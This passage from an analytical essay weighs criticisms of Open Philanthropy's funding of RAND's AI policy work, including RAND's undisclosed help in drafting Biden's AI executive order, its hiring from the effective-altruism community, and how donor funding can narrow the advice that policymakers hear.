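Other critics object more to the donors' priorities than to their investments. Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy's spending had made it hard to find policy experts willing to publicly criticize the focus on catastrophic risk. He argued that with so much money available for one subject, think tanks began repeating the same view to one another, while policymakers had less time for problems such as privacy, bias and copyright.

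Some critics go further and call the focus on catastrophe a deliberate distraction that helps AI companies avoid costly rules. Bordelon thought commercial interests and sincere concern could both play a part. Even the critics he spoke to believed that most of the people involved honestly feared extreme risks.

The order covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as biological weapons and the largest AI models. RAND's influence on the safety and security section therefore did not crowd out the first three subjects completely, though they might have received more attention without it.

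Cruz's letter also contains evidence against this charge. To argue that RAND supported censorship, he cited two contracts on false and misleading information that the Department of Homeland Security awarded RAND in 2021 and 2022. He also cited a 2023 report on misinformation in virtual worlds and a 2024 paper on the risk that generative AI could spread falsehoods. These projects show that RAND was studying present harms, which other critics accused the movement of neglecting.

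Much of that work took place outside the AI center, so it does not show that the center had balanced priorities. A fair test would compare the center's budget by subject before and after the gifts, and look for projects on present harms that RAND turned down. Bordelon's claim about silenced critics is harder to test, because people who decide not to speak leave no record of what they would have said.

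### Disclosure of RAND's drafting help

The charge that RAND privately helped with President Biden's executive order on AI is largely correct. The public learned of its role from Politico in December 2023, more than six weeks after Biden signed the order. RAND then confirmed that it had contributed but did not release its drafts or name everyone who took part.

Sella Nevo of the Meselson Center objected to the tone of Politico's article, telling VentureBeat that it implied wrongdoing when RAND had given policymakers research for decades: "It is literally what we do." This is a good answer to the suggestion that advising the White House was improper, but it doesn't address the complaint about secrecy, because RAND could have advised officials and also published its advice.

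The law gave RAND little reason to do so. When an agency proposes a regulation, it normally invites public comments and posts them, so outsiders can see who asked for what. The White House does not have to do this for an executive order. Federal lobbying law also exempts written information that an official specifically requests, and the law on advisory committees generally does not cover one organization giving its own advice.

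RAND could have voluntarily published its recommendations on the day of the signing, with the authors' names and the source of their funding, with little harm to itself. Its leaders had already described many of the same ideas in public testimony, which weakens the objection officials might have raised that disclosure would discourage frank advice in future.

### Hiring from one community

VentureBeat also examined who wrote RAND's report on protecting model weights and concluded that all five authors, including Matheny, Alstott and Nevo, had strong connections to effective altruism. A count based only on previous employers would leave out many of these ties, since people can attend the movement's events or join its online groups without working for one of its organizations.

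Nevo thought the overlap was unsurprising. He said effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met some of them. This plausibly explains the first hires, but the explanation became weaker as universities, companies and government institutes trained more people, giving RAND a wider group to recruit from.

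The Washington Examiner makes the related point that donors often back people who already agree with them. If Matheny was worried about AI before Open Philanthropy funded him, the foundation did not need to buy his opinion. His published work on human extinction dates from 2007, long before the gifts, which supports this explanation.

A donor can narrow the advice officials hear without changing anyone's mind. Suppose ten equally capable teams want to advise the White House on AI, and two of them share a donor's fears. If the donor funds only those two and the others cannot afford to take part, officials will hear only the view held by a fifth of the teams, even if every adviser is honest.

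Other views also had advocates in Washington in 2023. Bordelon described a rival group of "effective accelerationists", who wanted AI to develop faster, and pointed to similar arguments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. But by his account, people who expected AI to be an ordinary technology with gradual effects struggled for money and attention. Records of whom the White House consulted would show how often officials heard from this last group.

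### Evidence of motive and changes after the inquiries

Emails and drafts could show who first suggested a provision and whether a donor commented on it. A witness could admit to following a funder's instructions. Personnel records showed that the government had reimbursed Georgetown for Ben Buchanan's pay, but they could not show why he supported export controls. RAND's emails could not show what the order would have contained without RAND's involvement, since another adviser might have made the same proposal.

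None of the letters clearly led to a change of policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Cruz wanted, but Republicans had been calling for that before Cruz wrote to RAND. Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024) reports that the Senate Commerce Committee rejected Cruz's amendment to rescind the order on July 31, 2024, voting 14 to 12 along party lines. According to Buchanan, the IPA remained in use under Trump too.

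RAND did not announce any canceled contracts or hiring changes because of the inquiries. Matheny left Anthropic's trust at the end of 2023, when his term was due to end anyway. Moskovitz responded more substantially to concerns about conflicts by transferring his shares, although no public account connects the transfer to a particular article or letter.
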